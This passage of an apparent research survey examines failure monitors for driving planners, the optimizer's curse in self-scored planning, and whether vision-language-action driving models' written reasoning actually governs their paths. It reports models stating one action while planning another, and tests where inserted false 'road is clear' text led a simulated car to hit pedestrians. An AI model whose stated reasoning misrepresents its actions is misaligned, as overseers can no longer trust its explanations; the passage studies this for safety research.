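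A failure monitor is a small model that learns to predict from a planner's latent features whether the plan will fail, for example by bringing the car too close to another. Researchers train it as they would a probe, keeping the planner frozen. The features are available as soon as the planner has run, so the monitor can raise an alarm before the car follows the plan.

### How RiskMonitor works

Xiong and colleagues, who counted collisions with detected objects on recorded drives, built a monitor called RiskMonitor. It predicts whether the planner's collision loss would be above zero if calculated with the true future positions of all objects. This is the one-metre rule they used for their count. The monitor has two versions with different inputs.

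RiskMonitor-T receives only the planning token, from which the planner computes its path, and motion tokens, from which the planner forecasts how other road users will move. An attention step combines these tokens, and a small network turns the result into a collision probability.

RiskMonitor-G also receives the planner's outputs. For each road user, these include the detected box, the forecast paths with their probabilities, and the offset between the road user's forecast position and the car's planned position at six points in time. For example, if the car plans to be 20 metres straight ahead after two seconds and a cyclist is forecast to be 21 metres ahead and 1 metre to the left, the offset is 1 metre forward and 1 metre left. This version also scores each road user separately and adds the highest score to its overall estimate, because hitting one road user is enough for a collision.

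About 8 per cent of the plans counted as collisions, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right about 92 per cent of the time. To counter this imbalance, Xiong and colleagues trained four copies of the monitor, each on all the collisions and a quarter of the other frames, and averaged their predictions.

### How well it predicts collisions

The table compares both versions with the simple check described earlier, which applies the one-metre rule to the planner's own boxes and forecasts. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the average precision, which summarises the share of correct alarms across all thresholds. Guessing would give an average precision of about 0.08.

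| Planner | Rule | RiskMonitor-T | RiskMonitor-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.79 / 0.37 | 0.82 / 0.36 | 0.90 / 0.62 |
| VAD | 0.72 / 0.38 | 0.85 / 0.40 | 0.91 / 0.51 |
| GenAD | 0.77 / 0.44 | 0.87 / 0.46 | 0.90 / 0.56 |
| SparseDrive | 0.78 / 0.48 | 0.88 / 0.46 | 0.91 / 0.55 |

RiskMonitor-T had no clear advantage over the rule in average precision. The rule's alarms are usually correct, but it gives every other plan a score of zero, so it can't rank the collisions it misses above safe plans. RiskMonitor-G was clearly better than RiskMonitor-T on all four planners. With its threshold set to catch half of the collisions, 47 to 63 per cent of its alarms were correct.

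Monitors often have low precision when failures are rare. *Drive the Thoughts* tested monitors that compare a driving model's written reasoning with its path. All of them had low precision, partly because only 9 of the 100 plans in the paper's main test set were unsafe.

Xiong and colleagues also counted false alarms per minute of driving, treating consecutive alarms as one event. At one false alarm every two minutes, RiskMonitor-G caught 34 to 54 per cent of collision episodes, depending on the planner. At one every 30 seconds, it caught 71 to 84 per cent. A car that braked hard at every alarm would be unusable at either rate. The validation data contain only 50 minutes of driving, too little to test a more realistic rate such as one false alarm per hour.

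### Collisions with objects the planner missed

A monitor that depends on the planner's tokens might fail whenever the planner misses an object. To test this, Xiong and colleagues set each monitor's threshold so that it raised an alarm on 10 per cent of the safe plans. They then measured the share of collisions it caught:

| Planner | RiskMonitor-T, undetected object | RiskMonitor-T, detected object | RiskMonitor-G, undetected object | RiskMonitor-G, detected object |
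|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 12.5% | 56.9% | 17.5% | 78.8% |
| VAD | 42.7% | 56.7% | 75.0% | 69.8% |
| GenAD | 48.3% | 65.8% | 63.8% | 77.0% |
| SparseDrive | 51.7% | 64.5% | 77.6% | 72.9% |

On UniAD, RiskMonitor-G caught 78.8 per cent of the collisions with detected objects but only 17.5 per cent (7 of 40) of those with undetected ones. UniAD makes forecasts only for the objects it tracks, so a missed vehicle has no motion token and no box. For the other planners, the monitor receives the 100 object tokens with the highest confidence. These may include a token for a missed vehicle, with confidence too low to count as a detection. This could explain why RiskMonitor-G shows no such gap on VAD and SparseDrive.

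Even on UniAD, RiskMonitor-T ranked most collisions with undetected objects above normal driving, with an AUROC of 0.83. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the tokens carry information about objects the planner failed to detect. But the tokens also carry information about the car's speed and plan, and some plans are riskier than others regardless of what is on the road, so the result could come from that information instead. Distinguishing these explanations requires a monitor that receives the speed and plan but not the tokens.

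### The latent-monitor audit

Advani and colleagues made this kind of comparison for VAD in September 2026. They trained the same type of small network on three sets of inputs:

- **Latent features:** the 512 numbers that VAD's planning head receives.
- **Observable inputs:** 24 numbers, made up of nine for the ego status, three for the navigation command and twelve for the coordinates of the six planned points.
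- **Both:** all 536 numbers.

They trained the monitors on nuScenes training scenes and tested them on the validation scenes, using several definitions of failure. The results, as AUROC, were:

| Failure | Latent features | Observable inputs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE above 2 m | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| ADE above 2 m or a collision | 0.844 | 0.900 | 0.890 |
| More than 1 m to the side of the human's path | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
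| Final direction off by more than 10° | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Within 1 m of a road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | not listed |
| Touching the road edge | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

A monitor using VAD's internal state (its latent features) reached an AUROC of 0.868, but one using the 24 observable numbers reached 0.924. Adding the latent features to the observable numbers gave no statistically clear improvement for any type of failure. The combined monitor scored slightly lower, but this doesn't mean that the features are harmful, because a small network given 512 extra inputs and the same amount of data has more chances to learn patterns that don't hold in new scenes.

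The observable inputs may have done better because they contain the information in a more convenient form. A monitor with only the latent features would have to learn to reproduce part of VAD's path calculation to work out where the car is going.

Whether internal access appears to improve prediction depends on the baseline. In predicting an ADE above 2 metres or a collision, the latent features had an AUROC of 0.844, compared with 0.753 for ego status and command alone and 0.815 for the planned path and command. Ego status, path and command together did better than the latent features, with 0.900.

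Advani and colleagues also tested whether VAD fails more often when its internal features are unusual for the training data. Unusual features predicted failure about as well as guessing, with an AUROC of 0.500 for the front-camera features and 0.526 for the BEV features. Many of VAD's failures therefore happen in scenes whose features are typical of the training data, and a detector for unfamiliar scenes would miss them.

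### Why clearance and road edges are stricter tests

A monitor that receives the planned path has an unfair advantage in predicting ADE, because ADE is calculated from that path. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and plans to cover only 12 metres in the next three seconds. If the human driver kept the same speed and covered 30 metres, the error is large. A monitor can learn that such plans often have a large ADE without any information about the traffic.

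Coming within 1 metre of a road user depends on where that road user is, which isn't among the 24 observable inputs. Neither is the position of the road edge. If VAD's latent features contain useful information about obstacles that the path doesn't reflect, they should help most on these tests.

A monitor using the latent features predicted clearance under 1 metre about as well as one using the observable inputs (AUROC 0.705 against 0.703). Giving the monitor the 32 most confident object tokens as well didn't help (0.697). For contact with the road edge, the latent features did worse than the observable inputs (0.780 against 0.818), and combining the two gave 0.802.

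A monitor that has no information about the surrounding objects can still predict how close the car will come to them, probably because the car's speed and path are clues to its surroundings. For example, a slow plan often means dense traffic, where other cars are close.

The clearance result is less conclusive than it looks, though. Two monitors with the same AUROC may catch different failures, so combining them could help, but the published table has a combined score for road edges and not for clearance. The clearance label also includes frames where the human driver passed just as close to someone, so some of these "failures" may be normal driving in tight traffic. The road-edge label, by contrast, excludes moments when the human's car also touched the edge.

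### Predicting a failure and explaining it

A feature that tends to be active when plans fail predicts failure, but it explains a failure only if it helped cause it, so that changing the feature would change the outcome.

In the test of the car's final direction, the navigation command alone had an AUROC of 0.795, because errors in direction are rare on straight roads and common in turns. But on strongly curved paths, all the monitors performed close to chance. A feature for "turning left" would therefore predict these errors well over the whole dataset without indicating which left turns go wrong or why.

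In some cases, using a predictive feature to choose actions would make driving more dangerous. Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, point out that hard braking often comes just before a collision in driving data. A monitor can therefore correctly learn that braking predicts danger, but a planner that chose actions to lower the monitor's predicted risk would then avoid braking. To prevent this, they add a penalty during training whenever braking harder raises the predicted risk.

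Jeon and colleagues also use a baseline, measuring how much better a probe predicts another vehicle's position from the network's features than from its raw inputs. When the model trained by imitation was about to collide, the probe's signal for nearby vehicles was weak and spread out until about a second before impact, when it became concentrated close to the car. They conclude that the model registers the dangerous vehicle too late to avoid it.

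This timing fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. They compared collisions with the average over whole drives, not with near misses. If the signal rises just as late before near misses, its lateness can't explain why the other cases end in collisions. Their experiments in which altering the features changed the plan are stronger evidence of a causal link.

### What RiskMonitor's results still support

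Xiong and colleagues compared their monitors with rules, measures of uncertainty and a network that received only the planning token, but not with a network that received only the ego status, command and planned path. The audit by Advani and colleagues shows why that comparison is needed, although it didn't test RiskMonitor. RiskMonitor-T's AUROC of 0.85 on VAD therefore shows that the tokens can predict collisions, but not that they contain a warning missing from the ego status, command and planned path. The warnings based on attribution maps lack the same comparison.

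RiskMonitor-G's results fit the audit well, because most of its advantage comes from the planner's outputs. On UniAD, adding the boxes, forecasts and offsets raised AUROC by 0.06 and average precision by 0.17. Scoring each road user separately raised them by a further 0.02 and 0.09. Xiong and colleagues say the tokens and the geometry complement each other, but they didn't train a monitor on the geometry alone, so the tokens may add little.

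The results show that a small network can predict many of a planner's collisions from the planner's outputs. This matters most for collisions with detected objects. RiskMonitor-G caught 70 to 79 per cent of these at the 10 per cent false-alarm setting. In those cases, the boxes, forecasts and path together contained evidence of danger, but the plan was still unsafe.

An alarm can also prevent crashes whatever information it relies on. Xiong and colleagues connected the monitors to UniAD in the NeuroNCAP simulator and made the car brake to a standstill at the first alarm. These are the shares of runs that ended in a collision:

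| Scenario | UniAD alone | With the rule | With RiskMonitor-T | With RiskMonitor-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 36.6% | 1.4% | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| Frontal | 85.2% | 81.6% | 43.6% | 55.6% |
| Side | 70.0% | 16.8% | 30.0% | 14.8% |
| Average | 63.9% | 33.3% | 26.5% | 23.7% |

The rule accounts for about three-quarters of the improvement from RiskMonitor-G. Much of the benefit therefore comes from acting on what UniAD had already detected and forecast. The learned monitors helped most in frontal scenarios, perhaps because they raised the alarm earlier. But every NeuroNCAP scenario is dangerous, so the benchmark doesn't penalise unnecessary braking. In the scenes used to set its thresholds, RiskMonitor-G would have raised an alarm on 6 to 20 per cent of safe plans.

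### How far the audit can be trusted

Advani and colleagues tested only two models, and the other one, LaneSegNet, maps lanes but doesn't plan. Large errors in its map were easier to detect from its predicted lanes (AUROC 0.825) than from its internal features (0.780) or from both together (0.811). Newer planners may hold more information that their outputs don't reflect, especially those that choose among many candidate paths.

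The monitors were also deliberately simple. On VAD, RiskMonitor-T had an AUROC of 0.85 for plans that come within a metre of something, while Advani and colleagues' monitor with object tokens had 0.70 for a similar label. The comparison isn't direct, because 7.7 per cent of plans fail by one definition and 12.8 per cent by the other. Still, given this gap, a better monitor might extract more information from VAD's tokens. Advani and colleagues also tried adding the latent features another way, by training a model on them to correct the baseline's errors, and again found no clear gain.

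LaneSegNet showed no clear gain in AUROC, but the 95 per cent interval for the change ran from −0.035 to +0.008 in the main comparison, so a small improvement is possible and a large one is unlikely. All the tests were open-loop, so they can't show whether either kind of monitor would warn early enough to prevent a crash.

### SAFER's predictions before its own collisions

Like GTRS, SAFER uses its own collision predictor to choose actions. It drives in the CARLA simulator with a world model, which predicts how the scene will change after a given series of actions. The simulator supplies the true positions of nearby traffic as a map-like picture, so faulty camera perception can't explain SAFER's crashes.

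Every tenth of a second, SAFER scores 270 possible action sequences, each 1.6 seconds long:

score = predicted driving reward − 50 × average predicted collision probability

It then combines the best of them into one plan and carries out the first action.

Qu and colleagues first tested the collision predictor on 450 recorded collisions from its training data, giving it the driver's actual actions. From one second before impact, it put the probability of a collision above 0.5 in 95 to 97 per cent of these cases. It never did so in 150 stretches of driving without a collision.

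They then tested it on 68 collisions that SAFER itself had while moving, using the plan SAFER had chosen at each moment. The median predicted probability stayed below 0.02 until impact. In the last 1.6 seconds, the probability went above 0.5 in only 4 per cent of the collisions with vehicles and 5 per cent of those with pedestrians, about three collisions in total.

The predicted probabilities were still usually higher before collisions than during safe driving. Compared with 300 stretches of safe driving, the AUROC was 0.89 two seconds before impact and 0.95 a tenth of a second before. The predicted probability stayed below 0.04 in every safe stretch, so a threshold of 0.04 would have raised no false alarms. But the median before a collision was below 0.02, so that threshold would have missed more than half of the collisions at any given moment.

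### Why the chosen plan looks safe

SAFER had already used the predictor to reject plans that looked dangerous. Suppose 10 of 100 possible plans would end in a crash. The predictor gives nine of these a high collision probability but wrongly rates the tenth as safe. The planner avoids the nine, so if the car does crash, it must have chosen the tenth. Testing the predictor only on the car's own crashes would then suggest that it never works, even though it identified 90 per cent of the dangerous plans.

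This selection effect can occur even when the predictor is unbiased overall. Suppose two plans both have a true value of 0, and the model's estimate for each is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The errors average zero for each plan, but the planner picks the plan with the higher estimate. That estimate is 1 too high in three of the four possible cases and 1 too low only when both estimates are low, so the average error for the chosen plan is +0.5.

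Qu and colleagues prove a general version of this result, known as the optimizer's curse. If a model's estimates are right on average for every fixed plan, then:

average overestimate of the chosen plan ≥ average value lost by not choosing the best plan ≥ 0

In SAFER's case, a plan can look better than it is because the model underestimates its collision risk.

The predictor seems to help SAFER avoid danger. At 315 moments, it gave a collision probability above 0.5 to the plan that SAFER's imitation-trained component proposed. In 98 per cent of these cases, the planner chose a plan rated safe, and in 92 per cent, no collision followed within three seconds. In a separate comparison, adding the collision penalty to the score reduced collisions with pedestrians from 20.6 to 12.7 per 100 kilometres.

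Selection probably isn't the only reason for the low probabilities, because the two collision tests differ in other ways. The recorded collisions came from the predictor's training data, while SAFER's own crashes happened on evaluation routes. The recorded test also used the actions that led to the crash. SAFER replans every tenth of a second, so it may not have followed the plan that the predictor rated as safe. Running some of the rejected plans in the simulator would show how well the predictor judges plans in the same scenes before selection.

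The same problem could affect GTRS. A good collision score for its chosen path is weak evidence that the path is safe, because GTRS would probably have rejected a path with a bad score.

Xiong and colleagues tested RiskMonitor on recorded drives using UniAD's plans from before its optimiser ran and SparseDrive's plans from before it rescored its candidates. Some of the collisions that RiskMonitor caught might therefore never have reached the final plan. The braking test is better evidence that RiskMonitor can catch collisions in final plans, because UniAD's optimiser was switched on. But if a planner used RiskMonitor to choose its paths, the remaining collisions would increasingly be ones that RiskMonitor fails to predict.

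## When a driving model writes out its reasoning, does the reasoning explain the plan?

A vision-language-action (VLA) model can write that it will slow down for an obstacle and then plan a path that doesn't slow down. In one example from *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add a cyclist to the road. Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would yield, but planned to steer without braking. A correct sentence about an obstacle, like a correct box around it, therefore shows that the model reported the obstacle, but not that the planner used the information.

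### How the text reaches the planner

A VLA model writes its reasoning first and then generates the path:

probability of text and path = p(text | inputs) × p(path | text, inputs)

The inputs (camera images, ego status and any route instruction) appear in both factors, so the model can compute the path directly from them without using the text. As with detected boxes, imitation training can reward a good sentence and a good path without making the path depend on the sentence.

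The main models connect the two in different ways:

- AutoVLA writes its reasoning and its action tokens in one sequence, so every action token can attend to the text.
- Alpamayo writes one sentence that gives a decision and its cause. A diffusion model then generates the path, attending to internal features of both the images and the sentence.
- ORION answers questions about the scene, the important objects and the driving decision. It then condenses its internal features into one planning token, and a separate path generator receives that token instead of the text.

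*ORION* (2025) argues that its model's written reasoning makes the driving interpretable, and shows simulated scenes in which the model identifies the right cause, makes the right decision and plans a matching path. However, the text and the path could match because both respond to the same car in the image. To find out whether the path depends on the text, researchers have to change the text and keep the images the same.

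### Editing the model's own reasoning

Manalu and colleagues, at the South Korean university KAIST, ran this test in October 2026. They let each model write its reasoning, edited the text, and generated the path again with the same images, ego status and random seed. They used five edits:

- **Delete:** remove the text.
- **Filler:** replace it with meaningless characters of the same length.
- **Swap:** insert the decision from another scene.
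- **Rewrite:** have a language model change the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right".
- **Negate:** reverse the decision with a fixed template, for example by replacing a stop for a pedestrian with a statement that the path is clear.

Any change in wording might move the path a little, so the researchers also paraphrased the reasoning without changing its meaning:

effect of an edit = path change after the edit − path change after the paraphrase

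If a rewrite moves the path by 0.8 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.2, the effect is 0.6 metres. The effect of blanking the cameras again serves as the yardstick. The table gives average effects in metres on 799 DriveLM scenes, which come from nuScenes, and 349 events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset:

| Model and dataset | Delete | Filler | Swap | Rewrite | Negate | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
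| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to missing or meaningless text than to a changed decision. On average, deleting the text or making it meaningless had 15.65 per cent of the effect of blanking the cameras, while the three edits that changed its meaning had 3.26 per cent. In Alpamayo-1.5, by contrast, deleting the reasoning made almost no difference, but all three changes of meaning moved the path. The rewrite had the largest effect, at 19.46 per cent of the effect of blanking the cameras.

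Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is only weakly coupled to the driving. For Alpamayo-1.5, comparing the effect of editing the reasoning with the effect of blanking the cameras may make the coupling look weaker than it is. Blanking the cameras removes the road and all the traffic, while changing one decision should have a much smaller effect. Suppose changing "nudge left" to "nudge right" should move the end of the path by 2 metres, with the two paths separating steadily. The average change would be about 1 metre, or 30 per cent of the camera effect, even if the model followed the text perfectly. The edited sentence also often contradicts the images, and a safe planner should resist a false sentence.

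In their object-removal test, the same researchers erased objects that the models had named as the reason for their actions: 157 for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. The models stopped mentioning the erased objects, but their new paths didn't always match their new reasoning. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's written decision changed from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left because of another vehicle, but its path stayed about the same. The researchers don't report how often this happened.

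### Does the path go in the stated direction?

Manalu and colleagues also checked unedited outputs. For every scene in which the reasoning called for a move to the left or right, they recorded which side the path ended on. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes and 66 of 74 PhysicalAI-AV scenes. The Alpamayo models did no better than chance: Alpamayo-1.5's path ended on the stated side in 71 of 155 scenes, and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121.

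AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which could explain why its agreement is high even though it responds weakly to edited decisions. An instruction to turn left could produce both a sentence about turning left and a path to the left, without the sentence affecting the path.

The side of the endpoint is a reasonable test for a turn at a junction but a poor one for a small nudge on a curved road. If "left" and "right" are relative to the direction the car is facing at the start, a bend of radius *R* shifts the lane sideways by about:

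sideways shift = distance² / (2*R*)

Alpamayo-1.5 plans 6.4 seconds ahead, which is 64 metres at 10 metres per second. On a gentle right-hand bend with a radius of 1 kilometre, the lane curves about 2 metres to the right of straight ahead over that distance. A car that follows the lane and nudges 1 metre to the left would still end up 1 metre to the right of straight ahead. The test also misses any nudge that ends before the path does, such as when the car passes an obstacle and returns to the middle of its lane.

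*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) reports a case like this. Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would nudge left around a trash bin, and its path did move left within the lane, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. Because the lane curved to the right, the path still ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading, so the endpoint test would count it as contradicting the written reasoning.

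Bends in the road may not explain the whole result. If left and right bends were equally common whichever direction the model stated, their effects should roughly cancel out, and a consistent nudge would still separate the median endpoints. For Alpamayo-1.5, the median endpoints for "left" and "right" were only 1 centimetre apart, compared with 7.06 metres for AutoVLA on DriveLM. Measuring each path from the centre of its lane would show how much of the mismatch is real.

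Agreement was higher when people judged the plans with the road in view. Yu and colleagues collected 150 pairs of sentences and paths from Alpamayo-1.5 in simulation. They first set aside 50 sentences as unreliable, 43 of them for containing an unsupported claim about the scene, such as describing a car in the next lane as directly ahead. They judged 74 of the other 100 pairs consistent. The sample included many scenes of ordinary lane keeping and following, where agreement is easier, so this result doesn't correct the 71 out of 155.

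Paths that were inconsistent with the written reasoning tended to be unsafe more often. Yu and colleagues judged 7 of the 26 inconsistent paths unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 consistent ones. An automatic monitor built on the language model Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 7 of these 9 unsafe paths when it received the car's position relative to its lane, and 5 when it received only raw coordinates. Even with the lane information, it also flagged 18 of the 91 safe paths.

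### Evidence that the text can steer the car

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) found that Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning had a stronger effect. They replaced the reasoning while the car drove in the CARLA simulator. On an empty road, text about a car ahead shortened the distance the model planned to travel in two seconds by 0.39 metres, and text about accelerating lengthened it by 0.08 metres. Reinserting the model's own text in the same way changed nothing. When the researchers inserted the text about a car at every step, the vehicle was 20.1 metres behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds.

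ORION's text also affected its path, but evidently through patterns that have little to do with the text's meaning. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted reasoning that the model had written before braking, the distance it planned to travel over three seconds fell by 0.44 metres on average. The same words in shuffled order reduced it by 0.43 metres, and repeating the single word "depicts" reduced it by 0.85 metres.

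The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that Alpamayo-1.5 responds to the meaning of the text and that ORION mostly doesn't. Nguyen and colleagues tested Alpamayo-1.5 on an empty road in a simulator it hadn't been trained on, so the images probably did less to counter the text's influence. They treat the effect sizes they measured for Alpamayo-1.5 as upper limits.

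They then put real obstacles on the road and inserted text saying the road was clear. Without this text, Alpamayo-1.5 always stopped. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. When a stopped car filled the lane, the false text had no effect. Reasoning may therefore matter most when an obstacle is hard to see, but the test doesn't measure how large or close an obstacle must be for the images to outweigh the text.

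How often a model's text and actions agree can be a misleading sign of whether one depends on the other. ORION's stated speed changes matched its driving in 74 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the scenario and distance. Alpamayo-1.5's matched in only 13 per cent of cases when a stopped car was 10 to 20 metres ahead. Much of this mismatch was a difference in timing, because the Alpamayo models tended to brake early and were already crawling while their text still called for slowing down.

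*Lost in Fog* (2026) reports that when disturbances to the sensor images changed Alpamayo-R1's explanation, the path moved by 21.82 metres on average, compared with 4.13 metres when the explanation stayed the same. This correlation needs similar caution, because a severe disturbance could change both outputs even if the explanation doesn't affect the path.

### Training models without reasoning or cameras

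Another approach is to train a model without reasoning and see whether it drives worse. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, built a dataset of about 50,000 examples from nuPlan, a collection of recorded drives. Each example has camera images, the ego status and route as text, and written reasoning that ends in a driving decision. They trained versions of one vision-language model with different parts removed and tested three-second plans:

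| Version | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything included | 92.56 | 92.38 | 2.15% |
| No reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 | 2.55% |
| No reasoning or images | 92.92 | 92.54 | 2.45% |
| No motion history | 82.82 | 87.93 | 5.09% |
| No ego status | 57.70 | 81.32 | 5.27% |
| No ego status or route | 54.56 | 79.19 | 6.58% |

Removing the reasoning, or both the reasoning and the images, made almost no difference to the scores, but removing the ego status had a large effect. Song and colleagues therefore propose the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis, that current training produces reasoning as a by-product, while the plan comes mainly from ego status and route information.

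The ablations are strong evidence of a shortcut, but weaker evidence that reasoning can't help. A planner without cameras could pass this test, as AD-MLP could on nuScenes, so there was little room for reasoning to improve the score. The ablations also compare separately trained models, so they show whether training with reasoning improves planning, but not whether a particular model's path depends on the reasoning it writes. Manalu and colleagues point out this limitation.

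In one test on a fixed model, Song and colleagues replaced the decision in its reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, and its closed-loop score fell only from 92.38 to 92.17. But a score can stay the same while the path changes, so comparing the two paths directly would have been more informative.

Their most convincing result comes from reversing the sideways part of the car's past motion, so that a history of moving left became one of moving right. The planned manoeuvre reversed too, but the written reasoning still supported the original direction. The researchers found this contradiction in every output they inspected. In these models, the motion history determined the direction of the path even when the written reasoning was correct.

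Reinforcement learning didn't repair the link between the reasoning and the plan. After further training, the full model scored 92.25 in open loop and 91.74 in closed loop, but the rewards covered position, speed and output format, and none measured whether the plan followed the reasoning.

### Questions about causes

A model might also write poor explanations because it doesn't understand what causes what on the road. Chembu, Rao and colleagues tested this in *CausalDriveBench* (September 2026) with 7,285 questions about nuScenes scenes. The benchmark divides visible objects into three groups. At a junction, for example, a green light is "active" because it lets the car proceed. A pedestrian waiting beside the crosswalk is "dormant" because the car would have to stop if they stepped out. A parked car off to the side is a "distractor".

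Some of the benchmark's questions are about which objects matter now, while others are about what would happen if something changed, or whether the car would have acted differently if the past had been different. For 1,000 of the questions, the benchmark has a reference path for the altered scene, so it can test whether a model changes its plan as well as its answer. A language model drafted the causal labels, and human reviewers corrected them in 46 per cent of the scenes.

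These are results for six of the 13 models tested. The last two columns give the ADE in the recorded scene and in a scene with a hypothetical change, such as a light turning red:

| Model | Correct answers | ADE, recorded scene | ADE, altered scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason-2 | 70.6% | 1.79 m | 3.46 m |
| ImpromptuVLA | 69.3% | 1.27 m | 5.69 m |
| ORION | 57.3% | 8.10 m | 7.88 m |
| UniDrive-VLA | 54.9% | 0.68 m | 2.90 m |
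| Alpamayo-1.5 | 36.9% | 1.31 m | 2.70 m |
| OmniDrive | 24.1% | 5.39 m | 4.51 m |

Four models scored below the 45.8 per cent expected from guessing. Cosmos-Reason-2, a general vision-language model that wasn't trained specifically to drive, scored highest. Alpamayo-1.5, which Chembu and colleagues match to the same underlying language model, scored 33.7 points lower. Some low scores may reflect a failure to follow the answer format, because the benchmark counts unreadable answers as wrong.

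Across all 13 models, correct answers and path error in the recorded scenes were almost uncorrelated (−0.1). UniDrive-VLA had the smallest path error but came seventh on the questions. Thirteen models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the result shows that a model can plan accurately on recorded drives without answering causal questions well.

Chembu and colleagues also replaced the models' reasoning with contradictory explanations in one scene, and Alpamayo-1.5's path didn't change. This conflicts with the average effects that Manalu and colleagues found over 349 events, but the images or ego status could easily have determined the path in that one scene.

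### Training the path to match the reasoning

Developers have tried several ways to strengthen the link. *Commit2Drive* (2026) lists some of them:

- SimLingo learns to follow language instructions by training on simulated alternative futures.
- DriveMA chooses a short description of the manoeuvre before generating the path, and training rewards agreement between the two.
- CF-VLA revises its chosen manoeuvre after considering what could go wrong.

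*WorkDrive* (2026), on roadworks, similarly rewards the model when its path curves in the direction it stated. It reports that path quality improves when the model describes its sideways movement correctly and the path matches that description, even if training doesn't directly penalise path error.

Foutter and colleagues measured the effect of such training in the most detail. They compared two versions of an Alpamayo model, one of which had additional reinforcement learning, on 200 examples. The additional training often made the path more accurate even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They therefore built Pinocchio, a model that checks five links between the scene, the description, the justification, the chosen manoeuvre and the path. During reinforcement learning, they gave their driving model one reward for accurate paths and another for passing these checks.

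They tested the results on about 20,000 driving scenarios from Germany, after training on data from the United States:

| Reward used after imitation training | ADE | Reasoning consistent overall | Path matches chosen manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 60.1% |
| Path accuracy | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 73.6% |
| Similarity to reference reasoning | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 78.3% |
| Path accuracy and Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 82.5% |

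Pinocchio scored 18 percentage points higher on overall consistency than a model rewarded for path accuracy alone, but its path error was about 4 per cent higher. Google's Gemini judged the final consistency and had also labelled Pinocchio's training data, so Pinocchio may partly have learned to produce what Gemini rates as consistent. In a separate check on 100 examples, Gemini's judgements matched those of the majority of human judges in 87 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the link.

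The safety benefit is less certain. Foutter and colleagues added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to images of 66 scenes. The Pinocchio-trained model's path responded appropriately in 31.8 per cent of cases, against 24.2 per cent for the model trained only for path accuracy and 15.4 per cent for Alpamayo-1.5. The Pinocchio-trained model's reasoning and path both responded properly, and for the same reason, in five scenes (7.6 per cent), against three (about 4.5 per cent) for each of the other two models.

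Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistency training also doesn't guarantee that the path depends on the text. A model could learn to predict its own path and write a sentence that fits it. The researchers didn't edit the trained model's reasoning to see whether the path changed to match.

The Alpamayo models provide some evidence on whether a model's path depends on its written reasoning. Alpamayo-1.5 received reinforcement learning intended to align its text with its actions, and inserted text affected its path three to five times as much as it affected Alpamayo-R1's. This training may not explain the whole difference, because Nguyen and colleagues say Alpamayo-1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data. But Manalu and colleagues say the two models differ only in the training after imitation.

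Other developers are moving away from full sentences. *XCoT-VLA* (2026), from the carmaker XPeng, replaces sentences with two to six special tokens that feed into path generation, mainly to save time. *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that reasons by proposing actions and predicting their outcomes in internal tokens. The paper reports that this model plans better paths than versions that reason in text or not at all. This supports the developers' case that reasoning can improve driving, but a passenger or investigator can't read these tokens as an explanation.

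A stronger link between the reasoning and the plan also makes errors in the reasoning more dangerous. On one empty simulated route, Alpamayo-1.5 repeatedly got stuck because its reasoning mentioned speed bumps and animals that weren't there. It failed all four attempts, then completed every attempt when Nguyen and colleagues replaced its reasoning with an instruction to accelerate. They suggest checking the reasoning for invented objects before it reaches the path generator, or limiting how much it can affect safety-critical decisions.

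## Does correcting the planner alone prevent these collisions?

Retraining only the planner prevented about half of the crashes two driving models had in simulated emergencies, but the same kind of retraining hardly helped a third model. These experiments freeze the perception layers, so a given image produces the same features before and after retraining. If the retrained planner avoids a vehicle it used to hit, the frozen features probably already held enough information to avoid it. A failure is harder to interpret, because the retraining may have been poor even if the features were good.

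### Generating scenes against one planner

Seyam and colleagues, who found that these two models had detected most of the vehicles they hit, retrained both models in October 2026. Recorded drives contain few emergencies, so the team generated 50 dangerous scenes for each model, designed to make its planner crash.

A program can find such scenes by adjusting another vehicle's steering and speed until the planner's path leads to a collision. But a camera-based planner needs new images after every adjustment, and rendering one scene takes about 1.4 hours on a graphics processor (GPU). Searching this way for 50 scenes would take roughly 4,300 GPU-hours. The researchers therefore built a copy of each planner that needs no images:

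copy's path = planning head(adapter(true positions of vehicles and lanes))

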